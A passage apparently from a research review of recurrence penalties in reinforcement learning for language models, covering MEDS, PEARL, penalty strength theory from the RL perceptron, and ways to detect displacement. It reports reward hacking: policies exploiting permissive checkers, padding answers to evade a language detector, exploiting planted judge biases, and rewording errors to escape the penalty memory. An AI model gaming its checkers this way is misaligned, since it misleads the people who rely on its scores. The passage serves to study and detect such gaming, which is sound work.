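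MEDS largely avoids this second effect because it subtracts its penalty before normalization, so the advantages in each group still add up to zero. PEARL enlarges only negative advantages, which makes the group's total negative. The total can also become negative in the version of answer counting where Song and colleagues subtract a constant.

A growing penalty does the most harm when it pushes the policy towards a wrong answer that the checker accepts. The memory stores only rejected answers, so it never records this error. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that accepted any response containing the word "python". A policy trained with it learned to write code-like text with invented output, and accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a sound checker. Checkers also accept wrong answers in practice. When the correct answer was 10,000 or more, one checker that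 Xin tested accepted every off-by-one answer it judged.

Agents show displacement within an episode. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, an agent trained without the repetition penalty saw mostly repeated observations in its failed episodes. When the penalized agent failed, it kept reaching new states until it ran out of steps. It also succeeded more often, so the extra exploration was useful overall.

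However, an agent's success rate can rise without a large drop in repetition. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the penalized agent repeated itself in 40.8 per cent of steps, against 43.3 per cent for the comparison agent. Its success rate was 13 points above the comparison agent's published result, so something other than reduced repetition probably produced most of that gain.

To detect displacement, a team could track how much of the probability lost by a penalized error goes to correct answers. It could also count distinct correct solutions separately from distinct wrong ones. The diversity rating that Liu and colleagues used combines the two. Pass@1 and pass@k on new problems would show whether the extra variety helps the model solve them. Entropy is a poor substitute for these measures because, across the runs of Decugis and colleagues, higher entropy went with less varied output.

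### Changing what the memory reads

A policy can also avoid the penalty, even without intending to, by making the same error in a different form. If two responses make the same mistake and only one falls into the known cluster, the update favours the other because it loses less reward.

How easily this happens depends on what the program stores:

| What the memory reads | How the policy can change it | What limits the change |
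|---|---|---|
| The final answer | By writing a different one | Song and colleagues exclude the answer tokens from the update |
| The environment's observation | By acting differently | The environment writes the text |
| The network's internal scores | Through its wording, and through any change to its weights | A frozen copy of the network removes the second route |

Observations are the hardest to change. Dupty and colleagues argue that their agent can avoid the penalty only by reaching a different state, but this assumes that the environment describes the same state in the same words. If an error message quotes the agent's command, the agent regains some control over the memory's input. Internal scores are the easiest to change because every update alters the network that produces them.

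Experiments on other kinds of scoring suggest that the risk is real. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that rejected all answers in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, but OLMo padded its English responses with repeated English words, so the language detector no longer labelled them as English. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy trained against a model that grades reasoning steps lost 43 per cent of its reward gain when the researchers rephrased its responses. In another, researchers planted eight biases in language-model judges, and policies exploited six of them within 68 to 478 steps.

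Freezing the network that produces the signature may not solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that exploited a frozen scorer of the model's confidence near step 100, while a scorer that changed with the policy held up for 150 steps. Confidence-based rewards also collapsed in longer runs elsewhere. Those scorers measured certainty rather than similarity between errors, so they are only a rough guide.

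Grouping errors in a second way that the reward never uses would expose relabelling. A MEDS run could group errors by final answer, or by the first wrong step, as located by a judge. If an error recurs less often under the memory's grouping but just as often under the second, the policy is still making the same mistake under a different label.

### Penalties that are too strong

The clearest theory of excessive penalties comes from a very small model. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, study a student that makes $T$ yes-or-no choices per episode. It earns a reward only if every choice matches a teacher's, and a penalty otherwise. For a student whose weights have fixed length, their equations combine into

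$$\frac{d\rho}{d\alpha} = \frac{\eta_1+\eta_2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(1-\rho^2)\,P^{T-1} - \frac{\rho}{2T}\Bigl[\eta_1^2P^{T} + \eta_2^2\,(1-P^{T})\Bigr].$$

Here $\alpha$ is training time and $\rho$ is the overlap between student and teacher, which is 0 for a random student and 1 for a perfect one. The chance that a single choice is right is $P = 1-\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the reward and the penalty, each multiplied by the learning rate.

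The first term, learning, grows in proportion to the penalty, while the second, noise, grows with the square of the penalty. A failed episode counts against all $T$ choices, including the right ones, so the noise from a large penalty can outweigh what the student has learned.

With $T=13$ and $\eta_1=1$, solving the equation gives three regimes. At a penalty of 0.2, a random student improves until it gets about 91 per cent of single choices right. At 0.3, training has two stable end points, one near 91 per cent and one near 52 per cent, and a random student ends at the lower one, barely better than guessing. At a penalty of 1, only the poor end point remains. Patel and colleagues call the middle regime "hybrid-hard". They also find that very small penalties speed up learning slightly and that training slows sharply near the threshold. Shorter episodes shrink the dangerous range, which suggests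 agents with long tasks are more at risk.

These thresholds don't apply to MEDS, because the model penalises every failure equally and has no baseline, whereas GRPO would cancel such a penalty. The trap also depends on step size: halving the learning rate removes it at a penalty of 0.3. Patel and colleagues' game experiments tested the strictness of the reward, so the result on penalties comes from the equations and small simulations.

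Researchers who train language models agree that failures can be weighted too heavily, but they disagree on the limit. Decugis and colleagues multiplied the negative advantages by a constant. Too large a constant blocked learning, most visibly in smaller models, where the update collapsed into a single direction that was the same for every prompt. Moderate constants helped, and the team used 2 to 3.3 for 7-billion-parameter models and 1.25 for a 32-billion-parameter model. PEARL's maximum of 2.72 is within the range used for the 7-billion-parameter models, and PEARL applies it to only a few decisions.

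*EAPO* (2026) varied the weight on negative samples from 0.05 to 5 in open-ended question answering, and larger weights did more to prevent the policy from collapsing. In *BAPO* (2025), by contrast, performance dropped and entropy fell faster when the update included more unlikely tokens with negative advantages.

The two results may be compatible because, as Peng and colleagues point out, penalizing an unlikely token mostly strengthens the most likely one. If so, a recurrence penalty would be safest on errors that the policy words the same way each time, and riskier on a common mistake with many rare phrasings. A strong penalty can also teach agents not to act, as happened in the theorem-proving runs.

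### Today's errors set tomorrow's penalties

With an error memory, a wrong answer raises the penalty on later answers, whereas under an ordinary reward it affects only its own score. A learner that planned across passes could therefore reduce its total penalty by varying its mistakes. In MEDS, twelve errors in one cluster lose 0.2 each, or 2.4 in total, while the same twelve spread over six clusters of two lose 0.11 each, or about 1.3 in total.

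The usual update doesn't reward such planning. The program treats the current penalties as fixed when it computes the gradient, so a response gets no credit for its effect on the memory. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive *hidden* when the learner behaves as if it were absent, and warns that changing the training set-up can make the learner start acting on it. Choosing the best of several MEDS runs by penalized reward would be such a change, because it would favour policies whose errors the memory fails to group.

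That paper also provides simple tests of whether a learner improves its score by changing its own future data. Its proposed remedy worked in those tests but performed poorly in a simulation of content recommendation. The tests do not involve recurrence penalties, and the reported MEDS and PEARL experiments do not test whether the policy responds to its own influence on the memory. Until someone measures this, a simple precaution is to choose runs and checkpoints by unpenalized accuracy on problems outside the training set.
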